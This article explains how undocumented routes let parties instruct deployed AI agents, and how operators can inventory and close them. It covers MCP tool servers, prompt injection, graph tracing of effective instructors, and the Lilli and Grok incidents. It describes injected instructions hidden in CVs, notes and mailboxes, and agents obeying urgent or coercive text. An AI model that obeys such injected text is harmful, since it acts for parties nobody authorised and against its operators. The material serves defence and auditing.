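# Undocumented access paths into deployed AI systems and how to keep track of them

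## How instructions reach a deployed AI system

An undocumented access path into an AI system is a route that lets a person, program or supplier change what the system does, and of which the organisation running the system has no correct record. This computer security problem has become pressing with the spread of agents, which are software in which a language model decides on actions and tools carry them out. A plain chatbot only returns text to the user, whereas an agent inside a company may read mail, look up customers and alter contracts. Most of the connections that let it do this also bring text back to the model, and that text can affect what the agent does next.

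An instruction path is any route by which a party's text, setting or code can change what an agent does. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to use. A path is undocumented when it works but the operator's records omit it or describe it wrongly. Authorised instructors are the parties the operator has decided may direct the agent, while effective instructors are all the parties that can direct it, authorised or not. The two groups may be identical in a small, new deployment, but they come to differ as people add connections, mostly without anyone deciding that the groups should differ.

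### One request, step by step

At a hypothetical wholesaler, sales staff reach an agent through the company chat. An employee asks the agent to move the renewal date for a customer called Harlow to March and tell the account manager.

The message goes first to the host application, the program that runs the agent. The host must assemble everything the model will need because the model, a trained program that continues a text piece by piece, keeps nothing from one call to the next. All the text the model receives before producing its next output is its context. The host starts with the standing instructions, which are the system prompt and settings that the model receives in every session. Under the instructions in this example, the model helps the sales team and may change renewal dates but must never change prices. The host adds descriptions of the available tools and may add an entry from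 memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions. It searches the company handbook and pastes in the page on renewals, which is a retrieved document. The context also includes the employee's message, which may be the shortest item in it.

The model then produces a request to use a tool, here a search of the customer database. Ordinary software runs the search and appends the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a cycle of reasoning, action and observation, which repeats until the agent completes the task or meets a stopping condition. The Harlow request might take four rounds: find the customer, open the contract, change the date, and send the message.

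A tool often works by calling an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. The system receiving the call normally requires a credential. The agent may have a service account, which belongs to a program and has its own permissions. Or it may have a delegated token, which lets one application act in another for a user and is usually issued through the OAuth standard. The contract system logs the new Harlow date as the agent's change if the agent used a service account, regardless of who asked for it, and as the employee's change if the agent used a delegated token. Neither log entry shows which text in the agent's context led to the change.

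Real agents can have many more connections than this. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) models a company whose departments use code repositories, an issue tracker, a knowledge base, customer records, a data warehouse, team chat, internal and external email and the open internet. All of these can contain text that someone other than the user wrote. Companies also chain agents together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that in a modern enterprise, a person starts a task and an orchestrating agent delegates parts of it to sub-agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a request at the end of such a chain carries the apparent authority of the whole chain, whether or not its origin was legitimate.

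### How the Model Context Protocol connects tools

Many agents now reach their tools through one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now governs it, according to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026). In July 2026, the project's blog reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate download counts, so this figure is better evidence that MCP is widely used than of how many agents use it.

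Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in the protocol: host, client and server. The host is the application that runs the agent. A tool server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. The server may run on the employee's own machine or on the internet under another company's control.

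An exchange begins when the client requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The host passes the list to the model, which selects a tool. The client then sends the call to the server, and the result is returned to the model. Servers can also supply resources, such as files and records, and prompts, which are templates for the context.

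Whoever maintains a tool server writes part of the context of every agent that uses it. That part can change over time, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change. *Tools* also requires clients to treat a server's annotations, the labels that describe how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

Under this design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects confidentiality but does much less for control, because text from all the servers still enters the same context. In a March post on tool annotations, the project's maintainers acknowledged that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be judged from any single server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

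Authentication is another weak point in record-keeping. In May, the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that authorisation was optional and that many implementations left out authentication entirely. The July revision of the protocol tightened the authorisation rules but still allows servers without authentication. It does make logging easier, because each request over the web now has a header with the name of the tool it calls, which a gateway can record without opening the message.

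More of these tools now also modify outside systems. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of about 177,000 tools in public repositories, in which the share that do so rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The study counted published tools, and companies may use a different mix. Still, a path into an agent matters more if the agent can change things as well as look them up.

### Why permission to write can amount to permission to command

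Databases once had a similar weakness. A website that pasted a visitor's entry straight into a database command let the visitor type their own commands, an attack called SQL injection after the language of the commands. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's entry goes in, so the database can never interpret the entry as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix fails for models. Natural language has no grammar like SQL's that lets a parser tell code from data, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

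Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside the model, only the next token (a word or part of one). The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat the sentence as an order.

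Hosts label each part of the text they send to a model as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), system prompts outrank user messages, and models should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Models have to learn to respect this ranking, and they do so imperfectly. The same paper reports that three frontier models complied with otherwise unjustified requests when the text imitated a model's own reasoning. In the case studies of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, most recently or most coercively.

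Researchers differ on how permanent this is. David C thinks a complete fix may never come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and adds that even a solution would leave gaps, because false data can steer an agent without containing any instructions. Training and labels make attacks harder in the meantime, but neither gives an operator a reason to leave a source of text off the list.

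Suppose a warehouse clerk at the wholesaler may add notes to customer records but may not change contracts. When the agent opens Harlow's record, the clerk's note enters the same context as the sales employee's request, and the agent does have permission to change contracts. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that acts on behalf of a less privileged party. Whether a particular note would get the agent to change a contract depends on the model and the checks around it, but the route exists either way. David C recommends that whenever an agent processes text from some party, its privileges be lowered to that party's. This rule would remove much of the danger.

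### Two directions of access

Who can instruct an agent and what the agent can reach are separate questions. Instructions travel from some party to the model, while the agent's own credentials give it access to other systems. Agents frequently hold tokens for mail, payment and cloud services, as *SoK* (2026) notes, and overly broad permissions make any misuse more damaging. Many organisations already keep a register of these permissions, but an accurate register can still omit every stranger whose text reaches the model's context.

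Undocumented instruction paths lead into a system, but outward connections matter too when they also carry text in, which is very common with agents. For example, a token might let the wholesaler's agent search a mailbox and send replies. The permissions register lists this on one line as mail access to read and send, but the same connection lets anybody who knows the address put text in front of the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, warns about tools in general because a two-way integration allows a tool to send potentially arbitrary instructions back to the model. A few connections run only one way or nearly so. A nightly job that sends the agent a fixed request is purely inward, and a tool that posts a figure to a dashboard and returns a fixed confirmation is very nearly outward only.

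### How a path drops out of the records

Some paths are never recorded. Setting up a tool server takes little effort and often needs no approval, so the NSA advises organisations to scan their networks for servers running outside approved change control. For example, an analyst at the wholesaler might connect the agent to a spreadsheet through a tool server on a laptop and tell nobody.

Other entries were correct when written, but what the path allows has since changed. The NSA observes that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or data without a fresh approval. The wholesaler, for example, might approve a tool that looks up delivery dates, and an update six months later might let the tool cancel deliveries. Everyone who can instruct the agent, including through a note or an email, could then cancel deliveries, while the entry would still describe a lookup.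 The same fault can occur within minutes, when an agent checks a permission at its first step and acts on it at its fifth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this stale authority. Agent frameworks rarely check the permission again.

A path can also stay open after it is no longer needed. For example, a consultancy finishes its work on the wholesaler's price list, but the agent's document search still includes the consultancy's shared folder. The folder may well appear in the records as part of a project that everyone believes is over.

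Finally, another organisation may control the path. The wholesaler's courier runs a tool server that reports on parcels, and the courier lets a subcontractor edit the status messages without telling the wholesaler. The wholesaler's inventory therefore lists the courier but omits the subcontractor, who can also write to the agent through those messages.

These faults can occur together, as when a supplier updates its server unannounced, but they do not all have the same remedy. Reviewing the existing entries can reveal a path that has changed or expired. To find a path that was never entered, someone has to search the systems directly.

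Security teams have an established practice of this kind for internet-facing systems, called attack-surface management. They continuously look for what an outsider could reach, rather than keeping a list of what the organisation approved. Most products start from a few known domain names or network addresses and use certificates and domain records to find others linked to them. *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025) describes an NCSC trial of ten such products with 27 organisations. One charity had listed a single domain and one subdomain, and the product found nearly 250 active subdomains. Other participants discovered services their security teams had not known about and websites they thought they had shut down. The charity is a striking case rather than an average one, and the participants were volunteers. Where the NCSC could compare products, each usually found some assets the other had missed,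 so even a good search gives only a minimum count.

The method carries over only partly to agents. It works for remote tool servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints by May 2026. The search has to be continuous, because in Padilla's own July measurements, 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one run had disappeared about three days later. Many of those were probably experiments on cheap hosting, and company servers may well last longer. But a scan from outside cannot find the tool server on the analyst's laptop, which no remote machine can reach, or the clerk's note in the customer record, which is not a server.

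## What an inventory of access paths has to record

An organisation that runs agents usually already has a register of its agents and a directory of its user accounts, but neither shows who can instruct a model. The wholesaler's register would contain the sales agent, and its directory would show that the warehouse clerk may add notes to customer records. Neither has a field for recording that the agent reads those notes, which is how the clerk could instruct it.

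Official guidance and commercial products mostly focus on lists of components. The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends a registry of agents, which operators should periodically compare with the agents actually running, and another of third-party components. An operator could keep both registries perfectly and still have no record of who edits the documents its agents read. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* describes a registry with four types of entry: agents, MCP servers, endpoints and skills. It has no entry type for people who can change what an agent reads.

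Microsoft goes further in its inventory for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. For each agent, administrators can see the creator, the owner, the channels where people can use it, and whether each connection runs on the end user's credentials or on those of the maker who set it up. This is a good starting point, but it is incomplete. The inventory gives only the number of individual editors and of editor groups, so a group with 600 members adds just one to the count. It has no field for who can edit the material behind a knowledge source. It also leaves out agents from the product's first version, and if an agent has more than 200 resources of one type, it shows only 200 of them, chosen at random.

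### One record for each path

A usable inventory has a separate record for each path from a party to an agent. A party with two paths gets two records, because closing one path leaves the other open. The table shows a record from an invented hospital, where an agent that helps ward staff discharge patients searches a shared folder of clinical guidance.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
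| Party | Who can supply the text, setting or code | Editors of the reference folder (600 staff on 1 December 2026) |
| Channel | The systems it passes through | Shared folder, then document search |
| Credential | What the party needs to use the channel | Ordinary staff login |
| Agent reached | The agent at the end of the path | Ward agent |
| Place of entry | Where the text appears in the context | Retrieved documents |
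| Actions | What the agent could do as a result, and under whose identity | Change the discharge list, book transport and message staff, through the agent's service account |
| Owner | The operator's employee who answers for the path | Head of clinical information |
| Reason | Why the path exists | Clinical teams maintain their own guidelines |
| Expiry date | When the path closes unless the owner renews it | 31 March 2027 |
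| Last tested | When someone last checked the path, and the result | 12 November 2026; test sentence reached the context |

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting checklist for recording the place of entry. It derives five ways to steer an agent system: through users' queries, tool results, retrieved documents, messages between agents, and third-party agents that bring their own instructions. However, it assumes that the tools come from a trusted source and that an attacker cannot interfere with the running system. Those assumptions are reasonable for testing a defence, but an inventory cannot make them, so it also needs entries for standing instructions, deployment code and tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the specification of a tool's inputs can hold further descriptions,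 which the model also reads.

The actions field should list what the agent is allowed to do, even where the party, like the wholesaler's clerk, is allowed to do much less. The inventory should also record the identity under which the agent acts. Shamir (2026) explains in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that this identity is often different from that of the person who invokes the agent.

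Someone can test a path by putting a distinctive, harmless sentence into a document in the folder, asking the agent a question on that subject, and looking for the sentence in the log of the agent's context. If the sentence is there, the path works, whether or not the model would have obeyed an instruction in the same place. Its absence is weaker evidence that the path doesn't work, because the search may have picked another page.

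### Effective instructors as a graph

With records in this form, an operator can draw the paths as a graph of nodes joined by arrows (directed edges). The nodes are parties, programs, agents, and stores such as databases and folders. An edge from *x* to *y* means that *x* can write to or call *y*. A store or tool counts as writing to an agent if its content can enter the agent's context, even if the agent fetched it, so a folder that an agent searches has an edge to the agent.

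For an agent *a*, the effective instructors are

*E(a)* = all parties *p* from which a directed path leads to *a*.

Let *E(a)* be the parties with a working path to direct agent *a*, and *U(a)* the parties authorised to do so. Anyone in *E(a)* but not in *U(a)* can direct the agent although nobody decided that they should. An authorised party with no working path does little harm, but suggests that the records are out of date.

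Edges lead out of parties and never into them, because a graph that included people's influence on one another would soon show everyone as an instructor of everything. This simplification fails when a person passes on text without reading it.

Computer scientists drew much the same distinction long before there were agents. In a mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol's *Permity* (2026), Alan Karp explained it with a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read a home page's file, but anyone who requests the page sees the file's contents. Karp calls the ability to invoke a program "permission" and the resulting effects "authority". Authority changes whenever the invoked program's behaviour changes, even if every permission stays the same, as with the update to the wholesaler's delivery tool.

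To find *E(a)*, the operator searches backward from the agent:

1. Put the agent on a list of nodes to examine.
2. Take a node from the list and find everything that can write to it or call it.
3. Add each of these to the list unless it is already there, and note the edge.
4. Repeat until the list contains no unexamined nodes. Every party on it is an effective instructor, and the noted edges show how that party reaches the agent.

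The backward search begins with the agent, which the operator certainly knows about, and each system's access settings supply the next names to trace. A forward search would have to begin with a complete list of parties, which the operator lacks. The backward search examines each node only once, so loops, such as the one between an agent and its memory, cause no trouble. The memory belongs in the graph because, as Acharya and Gupta note, false information from a tool can persist there and affect later sessions.

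### The hospital agent

The hospital's records list 43 instructors for its ward agent. Forty are ward staff who use it through a chat window, and three are prompt editors who maintain its standing instructions on an administration page.

The first round of the search identifies what can write to the agent or call it: the chat program, the database that holds the standing instructions, the deployment code (which assembles the context and starts the agent), the vendor's support console, the reference folder, and a mailbox that the agent reads for messages about discharges. The second round identifies who can write to each of these. The example assumes that each account belongs to one person.

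| What the search examines | People with access | Already counted | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing records | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Prompt database, other accounts | 14 | 0 | 57 |
| Deployment code | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Vendor's support console | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Reference folder | 600 | 40 | 645 |
| Mailbox | Anyone | – | No limit |

The three editors change the standing instructions through the administration page. The page saves their text in a database, and 14 other accounts can write to that database directly. Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's assistant, also kept its standing instructions in a database. Nine people can change the deployment code, but six of them already have database accounts, so the total rises by only three. If the hospital revoked only those six people's database access, they could still alter the agent through the code.

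The vendor's 25 support staff can open the console and change the agent's settings, and none of them appears in the hospital's staff directory. The reference folder has 600 editors, including the 40 ward staff already counted. The other 560 bring the total to 645 people, fifteen times the number in the records. Adding up the access lists would have given 691, because 46 people would have been counted twice.

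Patients, relatives and transport firms also write to the mailbox, and anyone else who knows the address can too, so the public can in effect give the system instructions. There is no point in counting more names until the hospital deals with this path.

The hospital closes the mailbox path by withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox. A clerk now reads the messages and enters the relevant facts in a form that the agent does not read. The hospital also restricts the folder to ten guideline editors, none of whom has another path to the agent. Removing the mailbox and the old folder permissions leaves 85 instructors, and the ten editors bring the total to 95. The ward staff can no longer edit the folder, but they still count as instructors because they can use the chat.

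That total of 95 is still more than twice the 43 in the records. The 52 people missing from the records are 14 with database accounts, three with access to the code, 25 at the vendor and ten guideline editors. The hospital must now either authorise and record each person's path or close it. The restrictions have made the agent safer, but the inventory will remain incorrect until the hospital does this.

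Closing a path takes work. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), a study of access in company networks, treats either revoking access or adding monitoring as a way to block an edge, and notes that an audit may be needed first. Only revoking access would remove a path from the hospital's count. With monitoring, the hospital might notice a suspicious email in time, but the sender could still reach the agent.

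*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a practical method for oversized groups. The analysis removes the whole group's access, then adds back only the accounts that had logged in. The hospital could do the same, adding back only the people who had recently edited the folder. The period has to suit the work, however. *Heat-ray* gives a week as an example of how long to observe logins, but hardly anyone would edit a guideline in a given week if it is revised once a year.

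### Whom to name and how far to trace

The hospital could record individuals or classes of party, such as "folder editors". Only individual names could have shown that six of the nine people with access to the code already had database accounts. But staff join and leave every week, so a list of 600 names is out of date almost at once. The public can be recorded only as a class. It seems sensible to name individuals who can change standing instructions or code, since they are few and powerful, and to use classes elsewhere. Each class needs a link to its current membership and a dated count, or it will hide as much as the 1 in Microsoft's inventory.

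Another choice is whether to record only formal rights over the agent or also influence over what it reads. A list of formal rights is shorter and easier to check, but it can miss access that people get in other ways. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes *de jure* transfer, in which a user gains the right to read some information, from *de facto* transfer, in which the user gets the information without that right, usually as a copy and with other people's help. It adds four rules for *de facto* transfer to an existing model of access rights. The paper is about information reaching a reader, but its reasoning also applies to text reaching an agent. Someone who can edit a folder that the ward agent reads has no formal right over the agent, but their text still enters its context.

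There is therefore a strong case for recording influence. But an inventory that treats every source of text equally lists a nurse who corrects a guideline beside an engineer who can rewrite the agent's instructions, and its readers may stop paying attention to either. The place-of-entry and actions fields distinguish the two, so an operator can sort by them and review the engineer's access monthly and the nurse's once a year.

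How far upstream to trace is harder to settle. The count of 95 includes only people who hold access today. A help-desk worker who can reset a nurse's password could log in as the nurse, and whoever manages staff groups could join the folder editors. If the graph included accounts and groups as nodes, it would show a path from both of these people to the agent. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) draws a useful distinction between the current and eventual bounds on what a program can do. The hospital's ten guideline editors are the people who can currently instruct the agent through the folder. If they can invite others to edit, the eventual group includes anyone they might invite.

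An organisation could trace access paths beyond its own systems indefinitely, but no customer can map every laptop at every supplier. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) starts from the principle that a resource is only as secure as everything that has control over it. An employee of Vercel, a cloud platform, had connected an AI tool to a work account, and the breach reportedly began on the computer of someone who worked for the tool's maker.

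An operator can set a workable boundary by tracing every path inside the organisation back to people and recording account and group administrators once, as a class that applies to all agents. For a supplier, the operator can record the company, how many of its staff have access and what they can change, and require notice when any of this changes. The inventory should state the boundary used, because readers otherwise can't tell who a count such as "95 instructors" includes.

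### What identity mapping offers, and where the graph misleads

Security teams already use such graphs to protect company networks. Dunagan and colleagues studied how an intruder on one computer could use the accounts of people logged in there to take over more computers, and then repeat the process. The nodes in their graph were machines, accounts and security groups, and an edge meant that one could control another. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, an intruder could reach many machines from almost any other, because access had built up through grants that were each reasonable. Their software, Heat-ray, proposed edges to remove and learned from an administrator's answers which removals were practical. With a few hours of the administrator's time, it found changes that would have cut the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start by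 96%. They examined only one organisation in detail, because such a map can guide intruders. A hospital's map of its agent needs the same protection for that reason.

The practice spread with BloodHound, a tool that draws such graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing access in Windows networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) calls the analysis standard practice in enterprise security. In July 2026, SpecterOps, which sells a commercial version of BloodHound, extended it to agents on Microsoft's platforms. Shamir, who heads research and development there, gives the example of an employee with few privileges who is allowed to use an agent. The agent connects to other services with the credentials of its maker, who has access to sensitive cloud resources. Each setting may look acceptable alone, but together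 they let the employee reach those resources through the agent. Someone who can edit the agent has even more power, because they can rewrite its instructions while it continues to act under another person's identity.

An operator that already has such a map should build on it, since it contains many, though not all, of the edges that a backward search needs. Identity mapping follows control over accounts and machines, and the relationships Shamir lists do not include one from a document's editors to the agent that reads the document. Judging by that list, the product would miss the hospital's 560 additional folder editors. It also deliberately omits some relationships, including the sharing of connections, until SpecterOps can collect and validate them reliably. This makes sense for a product that tells busy teams what to fix, but in an inventory it is better to enter a doubtful edge and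 mark it as unverified, because a reader cannot tell an omitted edge from one that somebody has ruled out.

An inventory can also show paths that don't exist. If the hospital draws its patient database as a single node, everyone who can write to any field appears able to instruct the agent, even if the agent reads only bed numbers. The hospital can remove these false paths by drawing one node for the fields the agent reads and another for the rest.

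Even a correct edge shows only that a step is possible. Dunagan and colleagues acknowledged that a firewall or a divided network may stop an intruder where their graph shows a path. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) handles this by giving each edge one probability that an attempt fails and another that defenders detect it. If a message to the hospital's mailbox had to pass three independent hurdles, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each, it would succeed once in a thousand times. But email costs almost nothing to send, and with a thousand independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A vendor's employee who kept trying would probably attract attention long before the thousandth attempt.

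Operators rarely have real likelihood figures for agents, and any they do have may change with the next model. This makes likelihood a poor basis for deciding which paths to list, though it is still a sound way to decide which to close first.

Records of what agents do can help correct the map. *PACE* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls, builds a separate graph for each run from an append-only record. The graph shows which data flowed into which action. If such a record contains a source that the hospital's map lacks, the map is incomplete. The map may also be incomplete when the records contain no missing source, because a path that nobody has used yet leaves no trace. With two independent lists of paths, one from access settings and one from run records, the hospital could also use capture-recapture, a statistical method that uses the overlap between lists to estimate how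 much both have missed.

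## Who can change a model's standing instructions

The hospital's records named only three of the people who could change the ward agent's standing instructions. An operator should trace access to these instructions before other parts of the context, because they apply in every session, while a note in a shared folder matters only when the agent reads it.

Several organisations may contribute to a model's standing instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a supply chain of prompts in which the model developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that these parties cannot fully see one another's instructions. An operator can therefore inspect its own instructions but has to ask or run tests to learn about its supplier's.

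### Tracing what comes before the user

The trace works backward from the request that the host sends to the model:

1. In a test copy of the system, send a trivial message such as "hello" and save the whole request, including its settings.
2. Find the file, database row or line of code that produced each passage and setting.
3. List everyone who can write to that source, including administrators and other programs.
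4. Make a harmless change there and see what record it leaves.
5. Repeat with each optional feature switched on and off, then add the influences that the request cannot show, such as training data.

| What shapes behaviour | Who can usually change it | Record a change should leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt text | Prompt editors, and anyone who can write to the file or table | New version with author, approver and time |
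| Template | Developers | Entry in the code's version history |
| Feature flags | Product managers, engineers on call, software that runs experiments | Old and new values, time, and share of users affected |
| Code that adds instructions | Developers, often on another team | Code history and release log |
| Model routing | Platform engineers and the supplier | Model name and version beside every reply |
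| Fine-tuning data | Data staff, contractors, and users whose ratings enter the data | Hash, sources and date, linked to the resulting model |
| Supplier's updates | The supplier's staff | Dated notice from the supplier |

A template is a prompt with gaps and conditions that the host fills in for each request. A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off without a new software release. In the Grok template that xAI published in May 2025, reposted in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), flags determine whether the model receives the passages about web search and memory. Whoever controls the flags can change the prompt without editing the template.

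Code can add text that isn't in any prompt file an editor would check. In *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that automatically inserts extra prompts at the end of a turn. The feature is deliberate and useful, but an inventory that covered only the main prompt would miss it.

Model routing, which determines which model handles a request, counts as an instruction path because two models can respond differently to the same text. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples, can change behaviour without adding text to the context. A reviewer can use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any character changes, to check that the examples are the approved ones, but not whether they teach the right behaviour. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*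 (2025), a European standard, includes operational feedback among the training sources that developers should document. If a company trains on its users' ratings, those users belong in the inventory.

### Lilli: a database table with authority over an assistant

On 28 February 2026 an agent built by CodeWall, a security start-up, began probing Lilli, the internal assistant McKinsey launched in 2023, from the internet without a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, the addresses where an API accepts requests. Twenty-two required no authentication. One of these recorded searches in a database and was open to SQL injection, because the developers had parameterised the values in each request but not the field names. CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and write to the entire production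 database, which also held Lilli's system prompts.

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) followed on 11 March, two days after CodeWall went public. It reports that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

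In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian distinguishes between what an intruder could have reached, what CodeWall's agent accessed and what it took away. CodeWall's total of 46.5 million chat messages may count database rows rather than messages its agent retrieved, and the company published no screenshots or other proof. McKinsey's statement is about access, so both companies' accounts could be true. They are harder to reconcile on the 728,000 files that CodeWall lists as exposed, because ig.technology reports that McKinsey said the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk.

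CodeWall sells automated security testing and had an interest in a dramatic story, as The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out. But its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. The public record seems to support the general account of the incident but not every number or step, as D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*.

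There is less evidence about the prompts. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them but does not report trying to do so. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's post counts 95 configurations and does not specify how many its agent could have changed. McKinsey's statement does not mention prompts. CodeWall also says that changing a prompt leaves no log trail, which Kiledjian considers too absolute because some databases log such changes.

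If CodeWall is right about the write access, anyone on the internet could have changed Lilli's standing instructions. The path ran from an open endpoint, through the application's database account, to the table of prompts. A list of prompt editors would not have included this path. Any account that could write to that table could change the assistant's instructions, whatever the account was meant to do.

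An operator can block this kind of path by giving the application read-only access to its central prompts and letting only a separate release process change them. The same flaw could then still expose conversations, but it could not change those prompts. This would not work for assistants that users build themselves, because the application has to save their prompts. CodeWall counted 384,000 assistants on McKinsey's platform, so this exception could be large there.

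### Grok: three changes in six months

In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added an instruction to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users could read Grok's prompts, and several pointed out the new line, which xAI then removed. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working. The incident does support making prompts public, but review had failed, because one person could change the answers for everybody and users caught the change only after it was live.

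Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that on 14 May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and streaming services. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI admitted that the change to Grok's prompt had bypassed the code review it already had in place. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, began publishing its prompts on GitHub, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. A review is binding only if the system that updates the live prompt rejects any version without a recorded approval.

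The July failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that ran before the Grok bot, rather than editing the prompt itself. The update appended deprecated instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes the antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies Grok produced. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

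xAI's explanation, reposted in full on *Groks instructies*, describes tests of the model on its own and then of the whole bot, including its special system prompt. Such tests protect users only if the bot runs with the same assembled text afterwards. A reviewer who checked the prompt file that night would probably have found nothing wrong. xAI had to experiment with the instructions to find the lines responsible. It then deleted the old set, restructured the system, tested it on simulations of the posts that had caused trouble, and added monitoring and pre-release checks, without giving details of them.

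The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a prompt edit would not make other companies' models reply this way, so Grok's training must also be partly responsible. The prompt edit and the training may both have contributed. Operators have more reason to watch a model's instructions closely if the model is weakly trained.

### Comparing the assembled context with the approved version

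The three Grok changes entered by different routes, but all of them altered the text that the model received. That makes the finished context the best place for the main check, which an operator can build into the host:

1. Record the full context at the last point before it leaves for the model, after every template, flag and piece of code has run. Include tool descriptions and settings.
2. Label each segment with its source, such as a file and version, a program, a tool or the user.
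3. Compare the hash of each fixed segment with the approved one. For parts that vary, such as the date, check that the content has the expected form.
4. Look for segments that are missing or out of order.
5. Raise an alarm, or refuse to send the request, if a segment has no approved source or does not match.

The host has to attach the labels itself and keep them separate from the text, because anyone who can write text can imitate a label. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar check, in which the software computes a hash from each prompt's origin, content and metadata. If a hash does not match, the software can reject the prompt and log the whole request.

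Ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 versions of one prompt, so approving every possible context as a whole soon becomes impractical. It is easier to approve each segment once, along with the conditions under which it may appear. The approved list should contain only current versions. Somebody had presumably approved Grok's deprecated instructions at some point, so a check against everything ever approved might have missed them. A check against the current list would have flagged the first request after the update.

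At the hospital, this comparison would reveal an edit made through any of the 14 database accounts, provided those accounts cannot write to the approved copy. The logs would also contain patients' details, so the hospital should restrict access to the logs and delete the variable parts sooner than the hashes.

The record should cover more than the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists four things to capture for each response: the prompt, the retrieved context, the template and the model configuration. Retrieved documents change too often to keep an approved copy of each, so *ContextNest* (2026) records which documents informed an interaction, who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them since.

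Comparing a model's context with the approved text won't reveal a bad instruction that was itself approved. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to make replies shorter. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained of worse results, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time under a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop from the new line. The company withdrew the line four days after adding it.

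### Signatures and version history

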